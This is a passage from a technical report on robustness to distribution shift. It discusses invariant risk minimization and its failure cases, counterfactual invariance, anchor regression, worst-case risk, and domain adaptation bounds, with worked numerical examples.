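| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM had lower accuracy in training, but its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a model trained on images without colour. Nobody had specified that colour was the unstable feature.

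The result has not proved reliable. In the later comparison by Jalaldoust and colleagues, IRM had a worst-case error of 65% after training with the same two colour rates. Their worst case can include a complete reversal of colour, which explains little of the increase over the earlier result. A fixed classifier's error changes linearly with the colour rate, so the accuracies in the table imply that the earlier model's error would be only about 34% under complete reversal. The two trained models must have relied on colour to very different degrees.

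### Why a predictor with no penalty can still vary

IRMv1 checks a single derivative in each environment, and a predictor might pass this check without being invariant, a risk already noted in the original paper. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found such a case in a two-bit version of the digits. Shape, colour and label are each +1 or −1. Shape differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment, while colour differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table compares the true average label with the output of the predictor that has the lowest training error among those that pass the IRMv1 check.

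| | Shape +1, colour +1 | Shape +1, colour −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True average, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| True average, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Output under the practical constraint | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Output under the full IRM objective | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In both environments the predictor is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree, and not confident enough when they disagree. The derivative is an average over all cases, in which these two errors cancel. More environments of the same kind would not help, because for a given predictor the derivative is linear in the colour rate, so if it is zero at two rates it is zero at every rate.

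When colour is wrong 90% of the time, the average loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 for the full objective, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. The practical version therefore does worse than ordinary training in this example. The difference is in confidence, since all three predictors still follow shape when choosing a label and so have the same accuracy. Kamath and colleagues also warn that IRM is fragile with finite samples, because a predictor that is invariant in the true distributions may not look invariant in the data drawn from them.

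### How many environments it takes

Even the full objective can fail if there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while others, the environmental features, relate to it differently in each environment. The raw input is a mixture of the two. When the mixture is linear and each environment provides unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than dimensions of the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases.

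Several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose every photograph has a score for grass and a score for sunshine, with the same random scatter in both. In one country the scores average 3 and 1 for cows, and −3 and −1 for camels. In another they average 1 and 3 for cows, and −1 and −3 for camels. Neither score relates to the animal in the same way in both countries, but their sum does, averaging 4 for cows and −4 for camels in each. A classifier that uses both the sum and the animal's shape satisfies the invariant risk minimization (IRM) constraint and makes fewer training errors than one that uses shape alone, so IRM selects it. That classifier goes wrong on cows photographed on a dark beach, where both scores are low. Adding a third country, where cows average 2 and 1, would show that the sum is unstable, and no other weighting of the two scores would be stable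 across all three.

With fewer environments than this, a classifier that ignores the invariant features can even outperform the best invariant predictor in training. The coloured digits have one unstable feature and two training environments, which is enough by this count, though the linear theorem does not strictly apply to images. Ordinary photographs have many unstable features, and few datasets come from that many distinct environments.

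For non-linear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one close to the training data and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so it scores almost the same as the invariant predictor on the IRM objective. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on almost every input, and if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 95% of the time. The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might still find a better one. But a low value of the objective is no evidence that a predictor will be reliable in a distant environment, where people wanted IRM to help. The same proofs cover several alternatives to IRM, such as penalising the variance of the error across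 environments.

In practice, too, the advantage was hard to reproduce. Kamath and colleagues cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, in which ordinary training with up-to-date networks and data augmentation did as well as the specialised methods. Researchers are still developing the method. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies the IRM perspective to learning without labels, and builds on earlier work that includes Bayesian and multi-objective versions of IRM. Neither these extensions nor the theory settles whether invariance helps on real data. Tests on tabular data come later in this report.

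### The right constraint depends on what causes what

IRM requires the distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every environment. Other methods require the features to have the same distribution, either overall or among cases with the same label. These requirements generally conflict. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the features among cases with the same label would have worked equally well on the coloured digits, but only because each digit was equally common in every environment.

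Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the choice depends on the causal direction. They start from a property Z of a text that should not affect the prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict whether readers will find it helpful. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if its output would be the same had Z been different, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z = z. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should leave the prediction alone. Ordinary data never contain both versions of a text, but a counterfactually invariant predictor must leave a statistical trace that one can check:

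| Causal direction | Why Y and Z are associated | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | common cause or selection of the data | f(X) is independent of Z among cases with the same label |
| Text causes label | common cause | f(X) is independent of Z overall |
| Text causes label | selection of the data | f(X) is independent of Z among cases with the same label, if the association is purely spurious |

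The first row applies to film reviews, where the writer's star rating shapes the text and Z is the genre. If romances get better ratings than horror films, even a perfect predictor will give romances higher scores on average. Forcing the averages to be equal would discard information about the rating. But the predictor should not give systematically different scores to four-star romances and four-star horror films.

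The second row fits helpfulness votes, which readers cast after reading a review. Suppose that detailed reviews get more votes, and that book reviews get more votes and are more cheerful than clothing reviews. Detail and product type then both affect votes, just as fires and burglaries both affected the alarm in the earlier example. Detail and cheerfulness are unrelated overall, but among reviews with many votes, one without much detail is probably about a book and therefore probably cheerful. A predictor based only on detail is thus independent of sentiment overall but related to it among reviews with the same number of votes, so the condition for film reviews would wrongly penalise it.

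Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with BERT, a language model from 2018. They added a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the text to see whether predictions changed. The penalty that matched the causal direction made the models less sensitive to the swaps. When the models predicted whether a product was tagged "Clothing", which is a cause of the text, the wrong penalty made them more sensitive than no penalty did. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on the original distribution. Without any penalty, the classifier that predicted helpfulness fell below chance once the association had reversed far enough.

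The method needs only one environment, but the analyst must measure Z and know the causal direction, which the data do not supply. An analyst who avoids drawing a full causal graph may therefore still have to determine the causal direction before choosing what to hold constant. A predictor can also satisfy the condition across the whole distribution while changing its output for individual texts, so satisfying the condition does not prove counterfactual invariance.

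### When invariance across the sources is enough

A theorem in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) connects the two traditions. The paper calls a representation φ(X) transportable if the source data and the assumptions determine the average label in the target for each value of φ(X). Given a selection diagram, which marks the mechanisms that may differ, one can work out from the graph whether a representation is transportable. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim then ask what the source data alone can establish about a binary label, and their answer depends on two assumptions.

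- Causal mechanistic stability: the source and target environments share a causal graph, and any mechanism that is the same across all the sources is also the same in the target.
- R-faithfulness: if a representation has the same relation to the label in two sources, this follows from the structure of the graph and the mechanisms that differ, and is not a numerical coincidence.

Under both, a representation is transportable if and only if its relation to the label is the same in all the sources. Comparing this relation across the sources is therefore a sound test (any representation that passes will transfer) and a complete one (any that fails cannot be transferred without further knowledge).

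Completeness holds because stability allows the target to be identical to any one of the sources. If the relation differed between two sources, the target could have either version, and the data would not determine which. For soundness, faithfulness and the observed invariance imply that the mechanisms that changed between the sources have no open path to the label given the representation. Stability implies that no other mechanism will change in the target, so the same paths stay blocked.

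Faithfulness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it must hold for every possible representation. The sum of grass and sunshine violates it, since that sum relates to the animal in the same way in both countries only because 3 + 1 equals 1 + 3. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that such sums exist whenever there are many unstable features and few environments.

Working without the graph can also reduce accuracy. In one simulation by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, one source matched the target in some mechanisms and a second source matched it in others. Only one input, a cause of the label, had a stable relation to the label across both sources. A classifier based on that input beat ordinary training on the pooled data, which did little better than guessing. A classifier that used the graph to learn each mechanism from the source that matched the target did much better than both, partly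 relying on inputs that were not causes. Knowledge about the target can also be hard to express without a graph. For example, an economist with data from the United States and China may be sure that India is identical to neither, but cannot use the stability assumption to rule out either possibility.

Source data cannot test whether a relation will stay stable in the target environment, so its stability there has to be assumed. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs in one room, taken in spring and summer, that people will use in autumn. If the rule for switching on the lamp was the same in spring and summer, they assume it will be the same in autumn, even though the days are shorter and the lamp is on more often. If the rule changed in summer because the household was saving energy, their theorem allows it to change again in any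 way. But if the rule held in both seasons and then changes in autumn, the assumption is false, and a representation that depends on the lamp can pass every test on the source data and still fail in autumn.

The coloured digits show how large the failure can be. If colour had disagreed with the label in 10% of cases in both training environments, the relation between colour and label would have been invariant, and nothing would have led IRM to discard it. A classifier that followed colour would have been right 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test, where colour disagreed with the label in 90% of cases. Invariant causal prediction, given two environments that did not differ, would almost always have returned the empty set.

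## The view that robustness depends on how large a change is allowed

A selection diagram shows which mechanisms might differ between environments but not by how much, and methods that compare environments treat a relation that has changed once as if it could next change in any way. A third group of researchers asks how large the changes are likely to be. In their view, a predictor is robust only with respect to a stated set of possible environments, and the best predictor for a narrow set is usually not the best for a wide one.

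### Worst-case risk and shift gap

The standard measure is worst-case risk, the largest expected error of a predictor f over a stated set S of environments:

worst-case risk of f = max over e in S of Eₑ[loss(Y, f(X))]

A measure of robustness means little without the set of changes it covers. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, usually to keep a model from fitting noise in a small sample. Suppose the inputs in the target carry extra measurement error, independent of everything else and with variance up to γ for each input. The worst-case squared error of a linear predictor with coefficients b₁, b₂, … is then its training error plus γ(b₁² + b₂² + …), which is the ridge penalty. Ridge regression is therefore the best choice when the inputs may become noisier in this way, but it may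 be a poor choice for other changes.

Worst-case risk ignores how likely each environment is, so a single far-fetched environment can determine it. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) uses a compromise in training, averaging the error over only the worst environments, such as the worst half. If the errors in four environments are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.25, the average of the worst half is 0.35, and the worst case is 0.40. On one synthetic dataset, training on the worst half gave 84.2% accuracy in a new environment, compared with 82.1% for the plain average and 81.4% for the worst case.

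The shift gap can be measured without specifying a set of allowed changes. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, define it as accuracy in the target minus accuracy in the source, which separates the accuracy a predictor loses in the move from the accuracy it started with. A small gap does not show that a predictor is good, because a classifier that guesses by tossing a coin has a gap of zero. The gap also describes only the target that was tested, and it can be large even for the best possible predictor if outcomes in that target are harder to predict. Work on agents, covered later, uses regret, which avoids this last problem by comparing an agent with the best policy in the same environment.

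### When the inputs may change without limit

Suppose Y = β·X + noise, where β is zero for any input that is not a direct cause of Y. Suppose also that the set of environments includes every intervention on the inputs, however extreme, and that the mechanism of Y stays the same in all of them. The causal coefficients β are then minimax, meaning that they minimise the maximum error across these environments (the worst-case risk).

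The reason is short. If an intervention sets the inputs to x, a predictor with coefficients b has expected squared error

(x·(β − b))² + variance of the noise

With b = β, the first term is zero for every x. If b differs from β in any coefficient, x can be chosen to make the first term arbitrarily large. Nastl and Hardt point out that this applies to a real target only if the data include all the direct causes of Y and the target differs from the source only by interventions on the inputs.

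The result concerns only the worst case. In the source, least squares by definition has the lowest error of any linear predictor. The causal coefficients can at best equal it, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that the difference in error can be large.

### A worked example

A cause X has variance 1. The outcome is Y = X + noise, and Z = Y + noise is an effect of the outcome. Both noise terms have variance 1 and are independent of X and of each other, and all means are zero. For example, Y could be the severity of a disease and Z a laboratory reading of it. In the target environment, the laboratory's machine is calibrated differently, which shifts Z by an amount a.

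A predictor that uses only the cause predicts Y by X. Its error is the noise in Y, so its mean squared error is 1 whatever a is. Least squares in the source gives (X + Z)/2, whose error in the target is

Y − (X + Z)/2 = (noise in Y − noise in Z − a)/2

The mean square of this is 1/2 + a²/4. Without a shift, that is half the causal predictor's error of 1. The two errors are equal when a² = 2, or a is about 1.41, which is also the standard deviation of Y. So the causal predictor does better only when the shift is larger than the ordinary spread of the outcome. The error of (X + Z)/2 grows without limit as the shift increases.

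Now suppose someone can say that the shift will be at most A in either direction. A predictor (1 − w)X + wZ has mean squared error

(1 − w)² + w² + w²a²

which is greatest when a is A or −A. (Weights that do not add up to 1 only add a further error proportional to X.) The weight that minimises this worst case is w = 1/(2 + A²), and the worst-case error is then (1 + A²)/(2 + A²). For A = 2, the weight on Z is 1/6 and the worst-case error is 5/6.

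| Largest shift A | Best weight on Z | Worst-case error with that weight | Error with that weight if nothing shifts | Worst-case error of (X + Z)/2 | Error of X alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/27 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 6.75 | 1 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | no limit | 1 |

The causal predictor is best only in the bottom row. With any finite limit, giving some weight to the effect lowers the worst-case error. But the benefit shrinks quickly as the limit grows, and someone who expects shifts of up to 5 would lose less than 4% by using X alone. In similar simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features gave the best accuracy in the target only after a strong shift. A later section covers how often real shifts are that strong.

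### Anchor regression

In the example, the analyst knew that Z would shift. Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, instead infers the likely directions of change from the source data. It needs an anchor, a variable that affects the system but is not affected by it, such as the hospital, year or experimental batch that a record comes from.

For any coefficients b, one can split the prediction error Y − b·X into two parts. The first is the part that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, this is each hospital's average error. The second is whatever remains. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

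average of (remaining part)² + γ × average of (part predictable from the anchor)²

γ sets how much the differences between hospitals count. With γ = 0, the method ignores them, which is the same as removing whatever the anchor predicts from every variable before fitting. Statisticians call this partialling out. With γ = 1, the two parts add up to the whole squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, a technique from economics that uses only the variation the anchor causes. If the anchor affects Y only through X and has no link to any hidden cause of Y, this limit is the causal coefficient, even when a hidden variable affects both X and Y.

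Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the objective above equals the worst-case risk over an exact set of shifts. Let M be the matrix of the anchor's direct effects on each variable, including the outcome and the hidden variables. The set contains every shift v for which

v vᵀ ⪯ γ M E[anchor anchorᵀ] Mᵀ

The symbol ⪯ means that, along every direction, the square of the shift is at most γ times the mean square of the shifts that the anchor caused in the source. The protection therefore covers shifts up to √γ times as strong as those in the source, but only in directions in which the anchor moved the system there. Least squares, which corresponds to γ = 1, already protects against shifts as strong as those in the source.

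Suppose the data on X, Y and Z came from two equally large hospitals, one whose laboratory reads 1 too high and another whose laboratory reads 1 too low. Anchor regression with the hospital as anchor gives Z a weight of 1/(2 + γ). Setting γ = 4 gives the weight of 1/6 from the table, without requiring anyone to draw a graph or know that Z is an effect of Y.

An example in the original paper adds a hidden variable H. The anchor is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X = anchor + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H and both noises have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but X also carries information about H, so least squares gives it a larger coefficient. In the target, a fixed shift t takes the place of the anchor. The mean squared errors follow from the equations:

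| Method | Coefficient of X | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| Instrumental variables (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With γ = 5, the predictor minimises the worst-case error over shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. Its error stays below the causal coefficient's until the shift reaches about 3.5.

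The theorem also covers cases that the minimax result for causal coefficients excludes, in which the anchor acts directly on the outcome or on a hidden variable. In these cases an analyst cannot recover the causal coefficient from the data, but the guarantee on prediction error still holds.

### Newer measures of robustness

Anchor regression needs an observed anchor and a linear system in which changes add a fixed or random amount to the variables. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) drops both requirements. It compares two environments through their second moments, the averages of the squares and products of the variables. The set of allowed environments contains any whose second moments exceed the average of the two by no more than γ/2 times the size of the difference between them. The worst-case risk over this set is the average of the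 two training errors plus γ/2 times a penalty. The penalty is zero for coefficients at which any small adjustment would change the error by the same amount in both environments. The predictor is linear, but the data need not come from a linear or even a causal model.

Another approach takes a trained model as given and searches for the change that would damage it most. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) uses the running example of a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a physician ordered a laboratory test, and any test result. The order is itself a sign of disease, so the model depends on physicians' habits. If those habits can change without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A model that predicted from age alone would be safe even there, but it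 would give up useful information to guard against something that will not happen.

Thams and colleagues therefore limit how far the log-odds of ordering a test may move, setting separate limits for sick and healthy patients. Suppose physicians test 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and each log-odds may move by at most 1. The two rates can then come no closer than about 60% and 40%. The partial transportability bounds described earlier depend on which mechanisms may change, whereas these limits also restrict how much each may change.

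One can estimate the model's error after such a change by reweighting the source patients according to how much more or less common patients like them would become. But a few patients may get very large weights, which makes the estimate unreliable, and finding the worst change by reweighting is computationally hard in general. Thams and colleagues instead use a quadratic approximation of the error, which suits small changes and can be maximised efficiently with existing solvers. When they tested a classifier that predicts gender from photographs, their method found changes that did more damage than those found by reweighting, and it took far less time.

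Causal knowledge still matters in this search because it shows which changes make sense. Altering the relation between disease and testing without regard to age could also change the ages of the patients in the hypothetical hospital, which no testing policy would do.

Other researchers measure how far apart two environments are. Behnam and Wang use the interventional kernel distance. A causal kernel gives the distribution of all the variables when a chosen group of them takes given values, and the distance is the largest difference between the two environments' kernels over every choice of the group. They state this bound for a new environment:

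target error ≤ largest training error + L × distance to the nearest training environment + estimation error

Here L limits how fast the prediction can change with the features. The bound is hard to use in advance, because computing the distance requires knowing the target's mechanisms. The distance also depends only on the environments, so in the worked example a shift in Z increases the distance by the same amount whether or not the predictor relies on Z, although only a predictor that relies on Z becomes less accurate.

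### When the size and direction are unknown

Most of these methods require a limit on the change, and critics can fairly object that nobody knows how large the next change will be or what it will affect.

Past data cannot be used to determine how large a change to allow for. Berarducci and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation: they fit the coefficients on part of the data and pick the γ that gives the lowest penalty on the rest. With unlimited data, the penalty is lowest when γ is infinite. A moderate value, such as the 9.2 they obtain in one example, therefore results from the error in estimating the limiting coefficients from a finite sample, and does not predict the size of the next change.

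Overestimating the largest possible shift does fairly little harm. In the worked example, planning for shifts of up to 5 when the true limit is 2 raises the worst-case error from 0.83 to 0.93. Planning for 1 when the shift turns out to be 5 gives an error of 3.33, when 0.96 was achievable. The predictor designed for shifts of up to 2 also has some margin, since it beats X alone until the shift passes 3.16. An analyst who is unsure of the size should therefore assume a large one.

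Mistakes about the direction of a change can cause much larger errors. Suppose the source hospitals differed in X but their laboratories all gave the same readings. Anchor regression then gives Z its least-squares weight of 1/2 however large γ is, and if the target's laboratory reads 4 too high, the error is 4.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing the anchor to match the robustness one wants, for example location if the model will be used in new locations. This works only if the source locations already differ in the ways that will matter.

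Thams and colleagues rely more on experts in the field, who must list the mechanisms that could change and set limits on how much each can change. In return, their method produces a specific worst case. A physician can probably judge more easily whether a hospital might test 60% of its sick patients and 40% of its healthy ones than whether γ should be 4 or 9.

One could also use the causal predictor without specifying the size of the change, but this still depends on a claim about its direction, namely that the mechanism of Y will not change. In *Causality and Distribution Shift*, Thams (2022) finds the greater stability of causal relations an appealing assumption but concedes that it is only an assumption.

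Suppose the shift in the worked example affects Y instead of Z, so that Y = X + noise + a, and Z follows Y as before. Predicting Y by X now has an error of 1 + a², which is 5 for a shift of 2. Predicting Y by (X + Z)/2 has an error of 1/2 + a²/4, which is 1.5 for the same shift, because Z, unlike X, reflects the shift. For shifts in Y of up to 2, the best weight on Z is 5/6, compared with 1/6 for shifts in Z of the same size.

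In two published examples, the causal coefficients are not the most robust. When a hidden variable shifts in an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the true causal coefficient does worse than partialling out, least squares and anchor regression at every strength of shift. In an example from Berarducci and colleagues, both the outcome and the inputs shift in the second environment. The causal coefficients are 1 for the outcome's cause and 0 for its effect, but as γ grows the robust coefficients approach 0.44 and −0.92, so the predictor relies mainly on the effect.

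If an analyst knows only that either Y or Z will shift by at most 2, the best predictor is (X + Z)/2. Its worst-case error is 1.5 whichever variable shifts. The causal predictor's worst-case error is 5. (X + Z)/2 is also the ordinary least-squares predictor, although the exact match depends on the two noises having the same variance.

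## The view that distance and shared information set the limit

To plan for a shift in Y or Z, as in the last example, an analyst has to know which variables might shift and by how much. Learning theorists try to do without that knowledge. They relate a predictor's error in the target to the distance between the source and target distributions, or to how much information the two share, without drawing a causal graph.

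Many of their results are upper bounds, which guarantee that a predictor's error will not exceed some value. The actual error can be far lower, so showing that something is impossible requires a lower bound, a proof that no method can get the error below some value.

### A bound with three terms

Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and co-authors developed the best-known upper bound between 2007 and 2010. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) presents it along with its many successors. The bound applies to yes-or-no labels and to a class of predictors chosen in advance, such as all straight-line boundaries.

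Write eₛ(h) and eₜ(h) for the error rates of a predictor h in the source and the target. Let h* be the predictor in the class whose two error rates have the smallest sum, and call that sum λ. For any two predictors in the class, compare the share of source cases on which they disagree with the share of target cases on which they disagree. The largest difference between these shares, over all pairs of predictors, is the discrepancy Δ. The bound then takes three steps:

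1. If h is wrong on a target case, either h* is wrong on it too or the two disagree. So eₜ(h) is at most eₜ(h*) plus the share of target cases on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most Δ larger than the share of source cases on which they disagree.
3. When two yes-or-no predictors disagree on a source case, one of them is wrong. So the share of source cases on which they disagree is at most eₛ(h) + eₛ(h*).

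Putting these together gives

eₜ(h) ≤ eₛ(h) + Δ + λ

Labelled source data give the first term, and unlabelled data from both environments give the second, because Δ measures how well one can tell source cases from target cases using the regions where two predictors disagree. If the best such test misclassifies 30% of the cases from each environment, Δ is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The third term, λ, depends on the target's labels, which the analyst usually lacks, and it cannot be computed from the source labels and the unlabelled data. In the two-worlds example, Δ is 0 in both worlds, but λ is 0.4 if X causes Y and 1 if Y causes X, so all the uncertainty about the transfer is in λ.

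The bound is also loose. A neural network could tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's almost without error, so for a class that includes such networks, Δ between those hospitals would be close to 1 and the bound would allow almost any error. Small classes have a smaller Δ, but the bound must still include an allowance for sampling error. This allowance depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled cases from each environment, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 0.57.

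Knowing the input distributions can be more useful when there are several sources. Suppose one hospital sees only children, who all have a condition, and another sees only adults, who never have it. The first hospital's model always outputs 1, the second's always outputs 0, and each makes no errors on its own hospital's patients. At a hospital that sees both groups, averaging the two models gives 1/2 for every patient. Redko and colleagues report a theorem by Mansour and co-authors that solves this problem when the target is a mixture of the sources. For each patient, the combination weights each model by how common such patients are in its source. Its error on the target is then no larger than the largest error any of the models has on its own source. In the example, this weighting uses the first model for children and the second for adults.

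### Which assumptions are enough

Three assumptions are common in this literature: covariate shift (the same P(Y | X) in both environments), a small Δ, and a small λ. The bound shows that a small Δ and a small λ are enough together. Ben-David and other co-authors proved in 2010 that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If covariate shift holds but only one of Δ and λ is small, then for any learning method and any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, some labelling of the target gives the method an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

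Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. Suppose a disease begins at a fixed age, everyone in the source is under 40 and healthy, and everyone in the target is 60. Whether the disease begins at 50 or at 70, P(Y | X) is the same in the source and the target, and a single cut-off age classifies everyone correctly, so λ is 0. But the source data are the same in either case, and the unlabelled target records show only that the patients are 60. These data can't determine which age of onset is correct, and a predictor that assumes the wrong one misclassifies every target patient.

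Redko and colleagues give an example with covariate shift and a small Δ. Source cases, all labelled 0, alternate along a line with target cases, all labelled 1. No point occurs in both environments, so a single labelling rule covers both, as covariate shift requires. Each predictor is a cut-off that assigns 1 below some point and 0 above it. Any stretch of the line holds nearly equal shares of the source cases and the target cases, so Δ is close to 0. One cut-off fits the source perfectly and another fits the target perfectly, but none comes close to fitting both, so λ is almost 1. The cut-off learned from the source is wrong about every target case.

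Covariate shift holds in that example only because the environments have no inputs in common. Chest X-rays from two hospitals could satisfy it for the same reason, whatever their labels were, because no two X-rays match pixel for pixel. The assumption helps only when combined with another, for example that similar images usually have the same label.

A common remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the source data to resemble the target. Another example in the survey shows that reweighting can help or hurt. Source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have label 1 except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which have label 0. The predictors are again cut-offs that assign 1 to cases below them and 0 to cases above. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, with an error of 10%.

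Now let all the target cases lie between 0.9 and 1. If they have label 1, as in the source, the cut-off at 0.7 misclassifies them all. Reweighting fixes this by giving weight only to source cases above 0.9, which have label 1. But if the target cases have label 0, the cut-off at 0.7 classifies them all correctly and the reweighted predictor gets them all wrong. The inputs are the same either way, so no one can tell from unlabelled data whether to reweight.

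Unlabelled target data can still be necessary. In a 2012 theorem by Ben-David and co-authors, the source cases lie in equal numbers at three points on a line, with labels 1, 0 and 1. The predictor must be a single cut, which can label the middle point and one end correctly, but not all three points. The target contains the middle point and one of the ends. A few unlabelled target cases show which end that is, but no amount of source data does, and choosing the wrong end gives an error of 1/2.

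### Adding the information in the trained model

The three-term bound applies to every predictor in the class, however someone trained it. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning*, take the training into account. If S is a source sample of n cases and W is the model that an algorithm learns from it, then

expected target error − expected training error ≤ √( 2r² × [ I(W; S)/n + D ] )

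I(W; S) is the mutual information between the training data and the model, which is how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the data. It is large for a model that memorises its training cases. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from source to target. To calculate it, divide each case's probability in the source by its probability in the target, take the logarithm, and average over source cases. D is 0 when the distributions are identical, and infinite if some source cases could never occur in the target. r² depends on how widely the loss varies, and is 1/4 for losses between 0 and 1.

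More data usually shrink I(W; S)/n towards zero, but D does not depend on n. Even with unlimited source data, the bound on the gap is √(D/2) for errors between 0 and 1.

The earlier X-ray example shows how loose this bound can be. Only the pneumonia rate differs between the source and the target. When it falls from 34.2% to 1.0%, D is about 0.94, so the bound allows the error to rise by as much as 69 percentage points. But the error of the rule "pneumonia if there is a shadow" falls from 13% in the source to 10% in the target.

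Wu and colleagues also work through a case where one can calculate the error exactly. The task is to estimate the mean of a measurement in the target by averaging n source measurements. Both environments have variance 1, but the target's mean is higher by 1, so D is 1/2. The expected squared error of the estimate is

1/n + 2D = 1/n + 1

The second term is the squared difference between the means. It remains at 1 even with infinite data, so in this case the divergence term is part of the actual error as well as part of a bound. The paper's general bound is much larger, tending to about 2.4 plus another term that is infinite if the estimate can take any value. The paper later derives tighter bounds for such cases.

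Even this exact error is specific to an algorithm that uses the source average without correcting it, so it does not limit what anyone can learn. If the means differ because the target's instrument reads exactly 1 too high, someone who knows this can add 1 to the source average. The expected error then falls to 1/n, although D is still 1/2.

### A ceiling on transported information

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, does give a limit. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the target, S for the source data, and C for whatever the two environments have in common. Assume that the source data are related to θ only through C, so that someone who already knew C would learn nothing more about θ from S. The information that C and S together carry about θ can be split up in two ways:

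I(θ; C) + I(θ; S | C) = I(θ; S) + I(θ; C | S)

By the assumption, I(θ; S | C) is zero. I(θ; C | S) cannot be negative. Therefore

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; C)

The left side is the transported information, the mutual information between the source data and the target's unknown parameters. The right side doesn't depend on the number of source cases, so it is an upper bound for any sample size. The bound also applies to any model trained only on the source data, since training cannot add information about the target.

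Suppose, for example, that ten independent fair coin flips determine the target, and that the source shares six of those flips. No amount of source data can then provide more than 6 bits about the target. Even someone who learned all six shared flips would have to guess the other four, so the chance of getting all ten right is at most (1/2)⁴, or 1/16.

The figure of 1/16 depends on which information is shared as well as on the amount. A source that reveals all ten bits with probability 0.6 and otherwise reveals nothing also provides 6 bits on average, but the chance of getting all ten right is then about 60%.

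The shared information can come from mechanisms that are the same in both environments. Suppose the ten bits describe five mechanisms, with two bits for each. If three mechanisms are the same in both environments and the other two are unrelated to their source versions, the environments share six bits. The remaining four must come from the target, so an analyst might save data by re-estimating only the changed mechanisms.

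The calculation assumes that the analyst knows which mechanisms changed. If the analyst knows only that two of the five changed, with every pair equally likely, and each changed mechanism takes a new value at random, complete knowledge of the source provides only about 3.6 bits about the target. Marking the changed mechanisms on a selection diagram therefore adds about 2.4 bits in this illustration.

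Source data may also be insufficient to reach the limit. In the two-worlds example, the direction of causation is the same in source and target, but observational data from the source contain no information about it. Missing information is sometimes harmless, though. In the earlier language proficiency example, New York's rule for becoming proficient was different and unknown, but the recovery rate did not depend on it.

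### What a source sample is worth

The ceiling is simple to calculate for coin flips, but real problems need a measure that relates sample size to error. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, provide one for classification with labelled data from both environments. They define a predictor's excess error as its error minus that of the best predictor in the class. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if, for some constant C and every predictor in the class,

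(excess error in the target)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error in the source)

When C = 1, an excess error of 1% in the source means an excess error of at most 1% in the target if ρ = 1, and up to 10% if ρ = 2.

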